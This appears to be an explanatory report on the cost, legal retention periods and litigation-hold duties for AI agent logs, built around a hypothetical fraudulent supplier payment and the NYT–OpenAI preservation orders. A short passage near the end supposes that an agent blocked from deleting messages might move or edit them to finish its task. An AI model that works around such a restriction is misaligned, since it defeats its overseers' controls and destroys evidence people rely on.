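Storage accounts for less than 3% of the larger fleet's total cost, while people's time accounts for about 82%. If storage cost ten times as much, it would still be only about a fifth of the total. The ranking of the three human costs depends on the assumptions, and a year without a dispute would remove one of them. Logging adds too little time to each action to matter here.

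OpenAI's search of its old runs after the Medicare breach also suggests that reading records costs more than keeping them. The search cost more than $500,000 a day, even though AI models did much of the reading. That is at least 12 times the cost of keeping one copy of the 50 petabytes involved, which would be about $42,000 a day at the storage price assumed above.

The weakest assumption in the table is that the model flags fewer than one action in 1,000. If it wrongly flagged 1.2% of actions, the rate at which Aegis flagged harmless tool calls, the larger fleet would produce 438,000 false alarms a year. Clearing them at three minutes each would take staff 21,900 hours and cost $1.64 million, nearly three times the table's total. A company choosing a monitoring system should therefore give more weight to its false alarm rate than to the price of running it.

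The estimate leaves out the engineers who set up the logs. Their work might add a large cost in the first year, but the company would need much of it anyway to find and fix faults. Anyone measuring the cost of an agent regime would have the same difficulty as GAO in separating compliance from other work, because engineers, auditors and lawyers would all use the same log.

### What makes the cost grow

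In the table, the larger fleet takes 100 times as many actions, but its compliance costs are only 70% higher, so the cost per action falls from about 95 cents to 1.6 cents. Testing a payment limit takes the same effort whether an agent makes ten payments a day or ten thousand. Small users of agents would therefore bear a heavier burden per action, much as Sarbanes-Oxley weighs more heavily on small companies.

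The fixed part of the cost depends on how many different agents and controls the company has, and on how often the models change. Ten agents that share one model, one set of permissions and one log need far less testing than ten from different vendors. The costs of storage and automated reading grow with the number of actions. The cost of staff review also grows if the company always checks the same share of actions, but checking a fixed number can be enough. To estimate a failure rate, a random sample of 300 gives nearly the same precision for a million actions as for a hundred thousand.

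None of these costs depends directly on the company's size. A firm with 20 employees could run agents that take a million actions a day, while a large manufacturer might use one agent to summarise meetings. Public float, which determines who needs an auditor's report under Sarbanes-Oxley, would therefore be a poor test of who should have their agents audited. It would also miss private companies, perhaps including the vendor whose agent approved the fraudster's account.

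The harm an action could do is a better guide to spending. Phoning the supplier for ten minutes about each of the 600 bank-detail changes would take staff 100 hours a year and cost $7,500. Preventing one $48,000 fraud would pay for more than six years of those calls. Reading 36 million routine actions would cost far more and might not have caught the payment, because the approval in the day 0 log looked normal.

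## How long the law requires agent records to be kept

No general US or EU rule sets a retention period for agent logs. Lawmakers have instead set fixed periods for certain kinds of records, such as audit papers, and certain kinds of businesses, such as stockbrokers.

One agent's records can therefore fall under several rules or none. Suppose a brokerage with offices in Los Angeles and Dublin uses an agent to screen job applicants and email clients. California requires the brokerage to keep the Los Angeles screening data for four years. From December 2027, EU law will require it to keep the Dublin applicants' logs for at least six months. US securities rules require it to keep the client emails for three years. A furniture maker that uses the same agent to order timber may not have to keep its log for any fixed period.

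| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | Minimum period | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs under their control | Six months | The system must record automatically; no set storage format |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Ledgers and customer account records; business communications | Six years; three years | If electronic, write-once storage or an audit trail |
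| SEC Regulation S-X, Rule 2-06 | Outside auditors of listed companies | Working papers and related messages | Seven years after the audit | No set format |
| California employment regulations | Employers with five or more staff | Personnel records and automated-decision data | Four years | No set format |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Information redacted from published safety documents | Five years | No set format |

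### The EU AI Act

The Act's high-risk systems are mainly those used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it is working.

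The Act names particular log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a watch list. These include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring agent has to decide for itself which fields to log. It could leave out who approved a rejection, which was the deciding field in the bank-detail case, and still argue that its log complies.

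Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, providers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers have the same minimum under Article 26(6), according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period.

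Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. A deployer whose agent runs entirely on the provider's servers may not control any logs. The firm that supplies the underlying language model is often neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, in which case neither article covers the copies of requests that the firm keeps.

None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set a start date of 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the three logging articles unchanged. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent whose provider replaces the model every few months might quickly lose the exemption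 if regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act, and fine a company that disobeys. This power covers the systems the Office supervises, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model. In a serious case, an order could be more useful than the six-month minimum, but it can preserve only the logs that still exist when the company receives it.

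### Rule 17a-4 and broker-dealers

US securities rules are older and more exact. Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep communications for three years. A separate rule requires investment advisers to keep them for five. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, sees no reason for the difference and wants three years for both.

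Rule 17a-4 covers communications that relate to the firm's "business as such", which clearly include an agent's email to a client about a trade. The prompt that led to the email is a harder case, because nobody sent it to another person. SIFMA's *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) would, according to Gibson Dunn, exclude the inputs and outputs of AI tools from the records that firms must keep. A firm would presumably still have to keep the email, but it could delete the inputs and outputs that explained why the agent had sent it.

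*17 CFR § 240.17a–4* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, also lists internal audit working papers among the records a broker-dealer must keep. A broker-dealer whose internal auditors test its AI agents must therefore keep the papers from those tests, even if it may delete the logs the auditors examined.

Until 2023, a broker-dealer that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes the alternative now available, a system with a complete audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, which individual made it. The firm must also be able to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone satisfies neither option because it cannot restore the original.

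The amended rule also covers access to records, which most retention laws ignore. Either an executive officer who can retrieve the records or an outside firm must promise in writing to give them to regulators. A cloud company that stores the records can sign a more limited promise not to obstruct an inspection, but only if the broker-dealer can open them without the cloud company's help. A contract term guaranteeing that kind of independent access would have let the payables company copy the vendor's trace on day 20 without asking anyone. SIFMA wants to abolish the cloud company's promise. According to InvestmentNews, it complains that the requirement has become "a major hurdle" to using cloud services and that the SEC has rarely if ever invoked the promise.

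### Audit papers, hiring data and safety documents

After Arthur Andersen shredded documents, the SEC required auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for seven years, including papers that conflict with the auditor's final opinion. This duty falls on the auditor, not the client. If the auditor copies 25 of the year's 600 bank-detail changes from the payables log, the auditor must keep those 25 copies for seven years, but the company may be free to delete the other 575 records. Management must keep evidence that supports its own assessment of controls, but the SEC has not set a retention period for it.

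California's employment regulations come closest to a retention rule for agent logs. Since October 2025, the records that employers must keep for four years have expressly included data that an automated decision system used or produced. The four years start when the record is created or the personnel decision is made, whichever is later. The wording is broad enough to cover a hiring agent's inputs and rankings, and probably its reasoning text.

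SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the redacted information for five years. The rule doesn't cover logs of what the developer's models did. If an agent broke into a website, the developer could delete the record a month later without violating this rule.

### The $48,000 payment under these rules

Annex III does not list paying suppliers or the work of the vendor's checking agent, and its entry on credit scoring specifically excludes fraud detection. The payables company is also not a broker-dealer, so most records from the run have no fixed retention period.

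| Record of the run | Fixed retention period |
|---|---|
| The bank's record of the payment order | Five years under US anti-money-laundering rules, if the payment went by wire |
| Log entries that the outside auditor copied | Seven years, for the auditor |
| The invoice and the ledger entry | No set number; US tax rules require them for as long as they may matter to a tax return, usually at least three years |
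| The fraudster's email | None |
| The payables agent's log | None |
| The vendor's trace | None |
| The model providers' copies of requests | None, apart from any period in a contract |

Securities law requires a listed company to keep books that reflect its transactions in reasonable detail. The company's lawyers might decide that the approval entry belongs in those books, but this requirement doesn't set how long the entry must be kept. The records that other rules require the company to keep for a fixed period are good evidence that the money moved, but they show almost nothing about why the agents accepted the new account as genuine. The vendor can delete its trace on day 30 without breaking any of those rules.

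Even the EU's six-month minimum would be too short for this company. If its financial year ends in December and the auditor finishes in March, the company must keep a log from early January for about 15 months to have it available throughout the audit. In most US states, a supplier of goods also has four years to sue over an unpaid invoice. Six months would have been enough for the Medicare breach, which OpenAI documented within eight weeks, but OpenAI was searching its own runs at the time.

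### What the texting fines show

The SEC's campaign against business messages on unapproved apps is the best evidence of how retention duties work in practice. Broker-dealers already archived email, but their staff instead used text messages and WhatsApp on personal phones, which the archives did not capture.

JPMorgan settled first, in late 2021, paying $200 million to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more*. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* reports that another 16 Wall Street firms agreed to pay $1.1 billion in September 2022. The accountants' newsletter The Trusted Professional quotes the SEC's finding that staff at these firms had "routinely" discussed business this way from January 2018 through September 2021.

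That is 45 months, and the practice may have begun before the period the SEC examined. Broker-dealers have to keep communications for only three years, so if the firms had archived the messages properly, they could lawfully have deleted the earliest ones before JPMorgan settled.

CFO Dive reports that the SEC fined 26 more firms in August 2024 after finding that supervisors and senior managers were among the offenders. A retention policy is unlikely to work when the people who enforce it are also breaking it. Three of the firms had reported themselves, and the SEC's enforcement director praised them for it, according to American Banker. The SEC was still settling cases in January 2025, but those cases may have concerned old messages, so they don't prove that the earlier fines had failed to change behaviour.

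The SEC counts 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since its 2022 fiscal year, an average of about $24 million per action. American Banker's total is above $3 billion, probably because it includes penalties imposed by the commodities regulator.

The SEC itself is now the harshest critic of these cases. Its April 2026 statement, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), describes them as a misallocation of resources that "identified no direct investor harm". The president of ICI, the fund industry's association, calls the penalties "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026). SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) argues that firms now keep far too many records at extraordinary cost, but its evidence comes from small,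 informal surveys of firms that would benefit from looser rules.

The critics may be right about the size of the fines. Their argument that no harm was proven is weaker, because an investigator would look for evidence of harm in the lost messages. Greenberg Traurig quotes the SEC's earlier position that preserved records are the "primary means" of monitoring whether firms obey the securities laws, including the rules against fraud. The SEC changed its view after its leadership changed, and neither side has shown how often the missing messages concealed anything serious.

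The law may also change. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither seems to have appeared by early December.

A retention period for agent records has no effect on records that never enter the archive. A company can prevent this gap more easily with agents than with traders who use their phones, because it can give an agent only tools that write to the log. But staff who paste client business into a personal AI account would repeat the texting problem almost exactly.

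### The opposing duty to delete

Agent logs contain a lot of personal data, and privacy law limits how long a company may keep it. The main such law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has largely retained. Troutman Pepper Locke, a US law firm, explains that the GDPR's data-minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which it is processed. The storage-limitation principle allows a company to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed retention period. A company that breaches either one can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

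The AI Act does not override these principles, and the 2026 amendments restate that data protection law continues to apply. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* suggests that the six-month minimum gives companies a legal baseline for their deletion schedules. A company that keeps a high-risk system's logs for three years has to justify the other 30 months. It cannot rely on a US retention rule alone, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as grounds for keeping data only if the obligation comes from EU or member state law. It would need another ground, usually its own legitimate interests, weighed against the interests of the people in the log.

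The payables company may fall outside the GDPR if it has no office in the EU and doesn't sell to or monitor people there. But Troutman Pepper Locke lists 16 US states with data-minimisation rules, including California and Texas. Most of these laws don't cover people acting in a business role, such as a supplier's sales manager, but California's does.

Personal data is harder to delete from an agent's logs than from an ordinary database. A customer's address that the agent read at step 3 can appear in a log hundreds of times, because every later request to the model includes it again. The model may also repeat it in its reasoning or in a summary. A company that receives a valid erasure request has to find and delete all of these copies, as well as the customer's row in the main database.

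A company that expects a lawsuit can't use privacy law to excuse deleting records if the law didn't require the deletion. Troutman Pepper Locke describes *Drips Holdings v. Teledrip*, in which a company expecting a trademark lawsuit cut the retention period for its Slack messages from indefinite to seven days. The company said it was protecting customers' data under California's privacy act. The federal court found that the act had not required the deletion and penalised the company.

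### Reconciling the two duties

The simplest approach is to store less personal data. The logging software can replace each bank account number with a code and keep the list that links codes to numbers elsewhere, under tighter access. If the same number always gets the same code, a reviewer can still check that the agent paid the account somebody approved. Under the GDPR, the coded entries remain personal data as long as the company can reverse the codes, but a leak would do less damage.

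Redaction works less well on emails and reasoning text, because software will miss some names and remove some harmless words. Redaction also makes replays less reliable. The company should therefore keep the full text for a while and delete it before the rest of the record. A schedule for the payables agent might look like this (the periods are invented).

| Material | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
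| Full text of each step, including reasoning | 15 months | A run from January remains available until the auditor finishes |
| The six fields for each bank-detail change, and the payment records | Five years | Suppliers usually have four years to sue |
| Hashes of all entries | Five years | They can authenticate any copy that survives elsewhere |

Separate retention periods for each kind of material are easier to defend to a privacy regulator than one long period for everything, because the company can give a reason for each period. But after 15 months, the company can no longer find out how the payables agent interpreted the fraudster's email.

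A hash kept after its content is deleted can still expose that content if it has few possible values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all within minutes and find the match. To prevent this, the logging software should add a long random value to each field before hashing it, then delete that value along with the field. The hash will then reveal nothing, but it can't authenticate a surviving copy unless the random value survived with it.

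Write-once storage prevents a company from erasing an entry early, even when a customer has a right to have it erased. One solution is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and store the keys elsewhere. Destroying a key and all its backups makes that person's entries unreadable while leaving the file intact.

Whatever schedule the company chooses, its software must be able to pause deletion of one supplier's records while continuing to delete everyone else's. If the software could only delete everything or nothing, the company would have to choose on day 20 between losing evidence and keeping thousands of other people's data without a good reason.

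## When a lawsuit requires agent logs to be preserved

After the supplier's lawyer sends a letter on day 20, the payables company must keep anything that bears on the missing $48,000, even if its deletion schedule calls for deleting it. US judges developed this duty to preserve evidence over many cases. Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic records, creates no new duty to keep them, according to its official notes.

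### What triggers the duty

Lawyers usually cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), known as *Zubulake IV* because the same lawsuit produced several rulings. Laura Zubulake, an equities trader, sued the bank UBS for sex discrimination, and some of the bank's backup tapes and emails were missing. The court held that a party that reasonably anticipates litigation must suspend its routine destruction of documents and start a litigation hold. UBS's duty to preserve documents had begun in April 2001, four months before Zubulake complained to the federal employment commission, because almost everyone who dealt with her already recognised that she might sue.

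*Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a guide from the US law firm Kilpatrick, lists the usual triggers for the duty to preserve records, including a complaint, a subpoena, an investigation order and a claim that the company itself has identified. The lawyer's letter is clearly a trigger, but the duty probably began earlier, on day 12, if the supplier's clerk telephoned that day about the unpaid invoice and staff then saw that the money had gone to a stranger.

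Suppose the payables agent read an angry email from the supplier on day 12 and filed it under "queries" without telling anyone. The company would struggle to argue that it had no notice, because it let the agent open its mail and Kilpatrick's list includes claims that a company should have become aware of. It is safer to have software forward to a person any message that mentions a lawyer, a claim or a missing payment.

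### Relevance, proportionality and control

The duty covers unique, relevant evidence that might be useful to the other side, including evidence that damages the company's own case. But the *Zubulake IV* court said a company need not keep every scrap of paper or every backup tape, and courts also weigh the burden of keeping a record against what is at stake.

For the $48,000 payment, the relevant material includes the day 0 logs, the fraudster's email, the supplier's old and new account numbers, the agents' instructions and any written rule about phoning suppliers. It probably also includes the logs of the year's other bank-detail changes. At the volumes and prices assumed earlier, these come to 1.2 gigabytes and cost about three cents a month to store, so the company can't plausibly call keeping them a burden. It can keep deleting unrelated logs, such as those of an agent that summarises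 meetings.

A party has to preserve only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". US courts disagree about what control means. Some require a legal right to obtain the record, while others, including federal courts in New York, also accept a practical ability to get it. Under the stricter test, the payables company controls the vendor's trace only if its contract lets it demand a copy. Under the looser test, the company might control the trace if the vendor has always sent traces when asked.

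### What a hold requires in practice

A litigation hold requires more than a memo to staff, though many companies treat it as one. Kilpatrick cites *DR Distributors v. 21 Century Smoking* (2021), in which a federal court found that telling a client to "save everything" is inadequate. Lawyers have to explain where the records might be, how to preserve them and how to turn off automatic deletion, and then check that people have done it. For AI tools, Faegre Drinker's *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat Logs* (2026) advises asking at the start which tools people use, on which devices, and how long each tool keeps its records by default.

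The payables company could easily repeat The New York Times's mistake of misjudging how long a system keeps its logs. The newspaper's lawyers ordered a hold on the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal tool that sends employees' questions to OpenAI's models. The employee responsible thought the system kept logs for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days, and some were lost. The newspaper then moved the logs to storage with a 360-day limit and made a second copy to keep for ten years. OpenAI and Microsoft, which the Times was suing, demanded the logs and testimony about the loss. The court refused because the logs were not relevant to the case. The payables company could not expect the same ruling, because its logs are the main evidence of what happened.

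A $48,000 claim would normally go to a state court, because federal courts hear contract disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. The basic duty to preserve evidence is the same in most states, according to K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026).

### The rules in England and Wales

English procedural rules state more of these duties explicitly. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains that the duty begins as soon as litigation is contemplated, and that solicitors must then tell their clients about it. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear larger commercial cases, a party must suspend relevant document deletion, write to relevant current and former employees, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from deleting documents they hold on its behalf.

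That last requirement would make it harder for an English payables company to ignore its vendor, although the vendor could reply that it keeps the trace for its own purposes. In *Provimi France v. Stour Bay* (2022), documents were destroyed under a retention policy because an in-house lawyer unfamiliar with common-law procedure had misunderstood what to keep. English law defines a document broadly enough to include prompts, outputs and system logs, but as of August 2026 Lewis Silkin knew of no English case on preserving them.

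### The dispute over deleted ChatGPT conversations

The largest American dispute over preserving AI records began when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles. Other publishers brought similar cases. One issue was how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The best evidence was the stored conversations, which the court calls output logs. OpenAI kept tens of billions of them but deleted others, including those users had asked it to delete.

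In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to order OpenAI to keep everything. She refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate the deleted conversations or anonymise them. She also described a hypothetical user who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

If many users did this, the surviving conversations would be a biased sample. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a copied article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The share among the surviving conversations would then be about 0.56%, so even a very large sample would give an estimate close to half the true rate.

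OpenAI never said whether it would save the deleted conversations without an order, so Wang issued one. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the deleted logs would add nothing to the billions it had kept, and that saving them would be technically difficult and override users' privacy. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued three days after the first, left the first in force but treated relevance and proportionality as open questions. She invited the parties to find out whether the deleted conversations differed from those OpenAI had kept.

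At a hearing later that month, she said the order was "not forever" and that users' data would not become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him as calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete conversations because they are infringing copyright. The inference is plausible, but the order also covered a very large number of people who had no connection to the lawsuit and had private reasons for deleting a conversation.

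The two sides later agreed to narrow the preservation order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to save newly deleted conversations as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving conversations from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named. This is closer to an ordinary litigation hold, which targets the people and accounts most likely to matter. The parties might have reached this agreement months earlier if OpenAI had proposed something similar in January.

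### Handing over 20 million conversations

Preserving a log does not automatically give the other side access to it. The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI challenged that order on privacy grounds in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), and the News Plaintiffs called the privacy concern a pretext in a letter (2025).

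Stein upheld Wang's rulings again on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". This standard gives a magistrate judge wide discretion, so another judge could reasonably order less.

Removing identifying details can also make the evidence unusable. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered it to remove identifying details from two further collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and produce them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI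 President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, including more than a million already in the 20 million sample, which it replaced with others. They also say it made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

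At least one of the publishers' allegations, that OpenAI took no steps to comply with the order, looks overstated. The October 2025 agreement, which the publishers' own lawyers signed, refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order. OpenAI could have created those tables and still lost a million conversations from the sample.

### What the case settles

The OpenAI orders confirm that AI conversations are ordinary electronic evidence, and that neither a user's deletion request nor a privacy law automatically excuses a party from keeping them. But these are trial-court rulings, which other courts need not follow. They also concern conversations between people and a chatbot, held by a company that was a defendant, whereas the payables company's vendor and model providers are not parties to the supplier's claim, at least on day 20.

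In the July motion, the publishers make two allegations that matter more for agents than the arguments about ChatGPT users. They say OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Most agents reach a model through an API. The publishers also say OpenAI denied having possession, custody or control of its business customers' ChatGPT logs. If a provider takes that position about the logs of an agent's requests, the customer cannot assume the provider will preserve them.

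A court order can also come too late to save agent logs. More than 16 months passed between the first lawsuit and the order to save deleted conversations. A vendor that deletes traces after 30 days would have destroyed the traces from when the lawsuit was filed long before that order.

The 2026 rulings on prompts mostly concern privilege, which is the right to withhold certain legal material from an opponent. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) describes a split between two federal courts. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York court found that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a consumer AI tool were not protected, while in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court let a litigant without a lawyer withhold similar material. A company has to preserve such records whether or not they are privileged, because it can't claim privilege over something and also delete it. A payables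 manager who asks a chatbot on day 21 whether the company is liable may therefore be creating evidence for the supplier. None of these rulings decides what a company must do with an agent's tool calls.

### Logs that nobody switched on

A duty to preserve records generally does not require a company to create them. If the payables company never switched on its agent's log, it has no day 0 log to save, and the lack of one does not by itself put the company in breach when the letter arrives.

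What happens after day 20 is less certain. K&L Gates advises companies to enable logging where necessary once they anticipate a lawsuit, and some older case law supports requiring it. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to save data about its visitors' requests, although the site had left logging off. The judge reasoned that the data already existed, if only briefly, in the server's working memory. She did not penalise the site for data it had lost before her order.

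An agent's prompts and tool calls also pass through working memory, so a court could apply the same reasoning to them. New logs might show how the agents usually treat a change of bank details, or record a second attempt by the same fraudster, though they would not reveal what the vendor's agent checked on day 0. Switching on a log is also inexpensive, and a company would have to explain its refusal to a judge. Switching off an existing log after day 20 would be much harder to defend than refusing to start a new one.

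### The vendor's ten remaining days

The payables company should write to the vendor on day 20. The letter should identify the run by its reference number and ask the vendor to suspend deletion and send a copy of the trace, along with the prompt, settings and source data the checking agent used. A request to "keep all relevant records" might reach somebody who can't tell which of several million traces are relevant.

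A third party to a dispute usually has no duty to preserve evidence unless a contract or subpoena requires it. But if the payables company writes to the vendor that it may hold the vendor responsible for the loss, the vendor can reasonably expect to be sued and then has its own duty to preserve evidence. The letter may make the vendor less friendly, but with ten days left, saving the trace matters more.

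If the vendor refuses, the courts may be too slow. Federal Rule 27 lets a party ask a court to help preserve evidence before a lawsuit begins, but it normally requires 21 days' notice before the hearing. If the company served a petition on day 20, the court could not hear it before day 41. The company could instead sue the vendor at once and ask for an emergency order, but that would be expensive for a $48,000 dispute.

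The company should write to its model provider on the same day, because under some contracts the provider keeps requests for only 30 days or not at all. The letter to the vendor should ask it to pass the preservation request on to the vendor's own model provider.

### Memory that the agent rewrites

Many agents keep notes between runs. After day 0, the payables agent's notes on the supplier might read "new account verified by vendor". When staff tell the agent on day 20 that the account belongs to a fraudster, it may replace that line with "account fraudulent, do not pay". This correction erases the best evidence of what the agent would have relied on if another invoice had arrived on day 10.

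Turning off automatic deletion would not have helped in this example, because nobody has deleted a file. The company needs a dated copy of the agent's memory before anyone corrects the notes or asks the agent about the payment. The agent can then keep working with the live version. The company also needs to copy the supplier's record before putting back the real account number, because that change could erase the fraudulent one. In any long run where the program replaces earlier text with a summary, the company needs to copy the text before it is replaced.

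If several agents share a memory, the copy will contain other suppliers' data. The company can limit who can open the copy and extract only the relevant notes for the lawyers.

### Does the company have to preserve the model too?

Courts do not appear to have decided whether the duty to preserve covers the model version an agent used. The answer probably depends on what the parties dispute. If the only issue is whether the vendor's agent compared the account with an independent source, the trace should be enough. If the supplier argues that the agent was so easily deceived that nobody should have used it, the lawyers may want to test that version.

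The payables company cannot preserve the model because it has no copy. It can record the exact version and settings, and ask the provider when it plans to withdraw that version. If the date is close, the company could run an agreed set of tests before then. The provider could store a model with a trillion parameters, each taking two bytes, in 2 terabytes, for about $50 a month at the price assumed earlier for logs. Keeping the hardware and software needed to run the model would cost far more, and a court might well find that expense disproportionate for one $48,000 payment. It could decide differently if thousands of customers had lost money through the same fault.

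The instructions, permissions and program code around the model are much easier to save than the model itself, and the company controls any that are its own. It should copy them before repairing the agent. A litigation hold does not require the company to leave a dangerous agent unrepaired, and Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars an opponent from using a later repair to prove fault.

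### Agents that go on deleting

Hold notices go to people, so an agent that tidies the company's mailboxes will not receive one unless somebody adds it to the agent's instructions. Without that instruction, the agent might delete the fraudster's email on day 30 as suspicious mail. K&L Gates similarly says of ordinary AI tools that telling employees not to delete anything is ineffective if the software keeps overwriting its own records.

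Adding "do not delete anything about this supplier" to the agent's prompt is weak protection, partly because the agent may not recognise that an email concerns the supplier. The company should remove the agent's permission to delete the relevant records, or copy them to storage that no agent can alter. It also has to find every other agent with that permission, including those that departments set up without telling the IT staff. The company gave the agent its access, so it would be difficult to blame the agent for a deletion the company could have blocked.

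If a company blocks an agent from deleting messages, the agent might try to move or edit them to finish its task. The company should therefore block changes as well as deletions and check the log the next day for failed attempts.

A hold for the payables company might run as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 | Stop scheduled deletion of the relevant records and remove agents' power to alter them |
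| 20 | Write to the vendor and the company's model provider, naming the run |
| 20 | Copy the agent's memory, instructions, settings and permissions before anyone changes them |
| 21 | Open the saved files, check that the day 0 entries are there, and look for failed deletions |
| 23 | Telephone the vendor if it has not confirmed in writing that it has stopped deletion |
| 25 | If there is still no confirmation, decide whether to ask a court for an emergency order |
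| 29 | Confirm that the trace still exists, if the vendor has not yet sent a copy |

The company should record who carried out each step and when. It also has to repeat the checks until the dispute ends, because a new agent or a software update can turn automatic deletion back on. It can then release the hold and delete the records on its ordinary schedule. Spencer Fane warns against keeping every prompt and output indefinitely, since an opponent in a later lawsuit could demand them too.

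## What courts do when agent logs are lost

Suppose the payables company's hold fails and a record of the $48,000 payment is lost. In federal court, Rule 37(e) limits what the judge can do about the loss. The rule took its present form in December 2015, and e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces it with the drafting committee's official notes.

State courts, which would normally hear a claim this small, may be stricter. New York's highest court, for example, held in 2015 that a jury may draw an adverse inference (a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it) even when the party lost the evidence through negligence. The federal rule is still the best place to start because it specifically covers electronic records.

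### Rule 37(e), step by step

The judge has to answer four questions before ordering anything:

1. Did the party have a duty to preserve the information at the time?
2. Has the information been lost? A copy in another system usually makes the loss harmless.
3. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to save it? The rule doesn't demand perfection, and a flood or the failure of a cloud service may excuse the loss. The judge may still ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it.
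4. Is the information impossible to restore or replace, for example from another company's records?

The judge can act under Rule 37(e) only if all four answers are yes. The measures available then depend on prejudice and intent.

Prejudice means that the loss harmed the other side's case. If the judge finds prejudice, they may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure it. For example, the judge could let the jury hear how the record disappeared, or stop the company from using a document that the lost log might have contradicted. The judge can't use this power to bar all the evidence for a party's central claim, because that would amount to deciding the case.

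Intent means that the party acted to deprive its opponent of the information in the lawsuit. The judge must find this intent before presuming that the information was unfavourable, telling jurors that they may or must presume so, dismissing the case, or entering a default judgment (a win for the other side without a trial). The judge doesn't have to find prejudice separately, but should choose a milder measure if the lost record was unimportant.

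### Why negligence is no longer enough

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through negligence could justify an adverse inference. *Rule 37(e)* (Joseph, 2015) lists five courts that allowed one in at least some circumstances. The 2015 amendment to Rule 37(e) ended this for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence, so a judge may treat a lost paper file more severely than a lost log.

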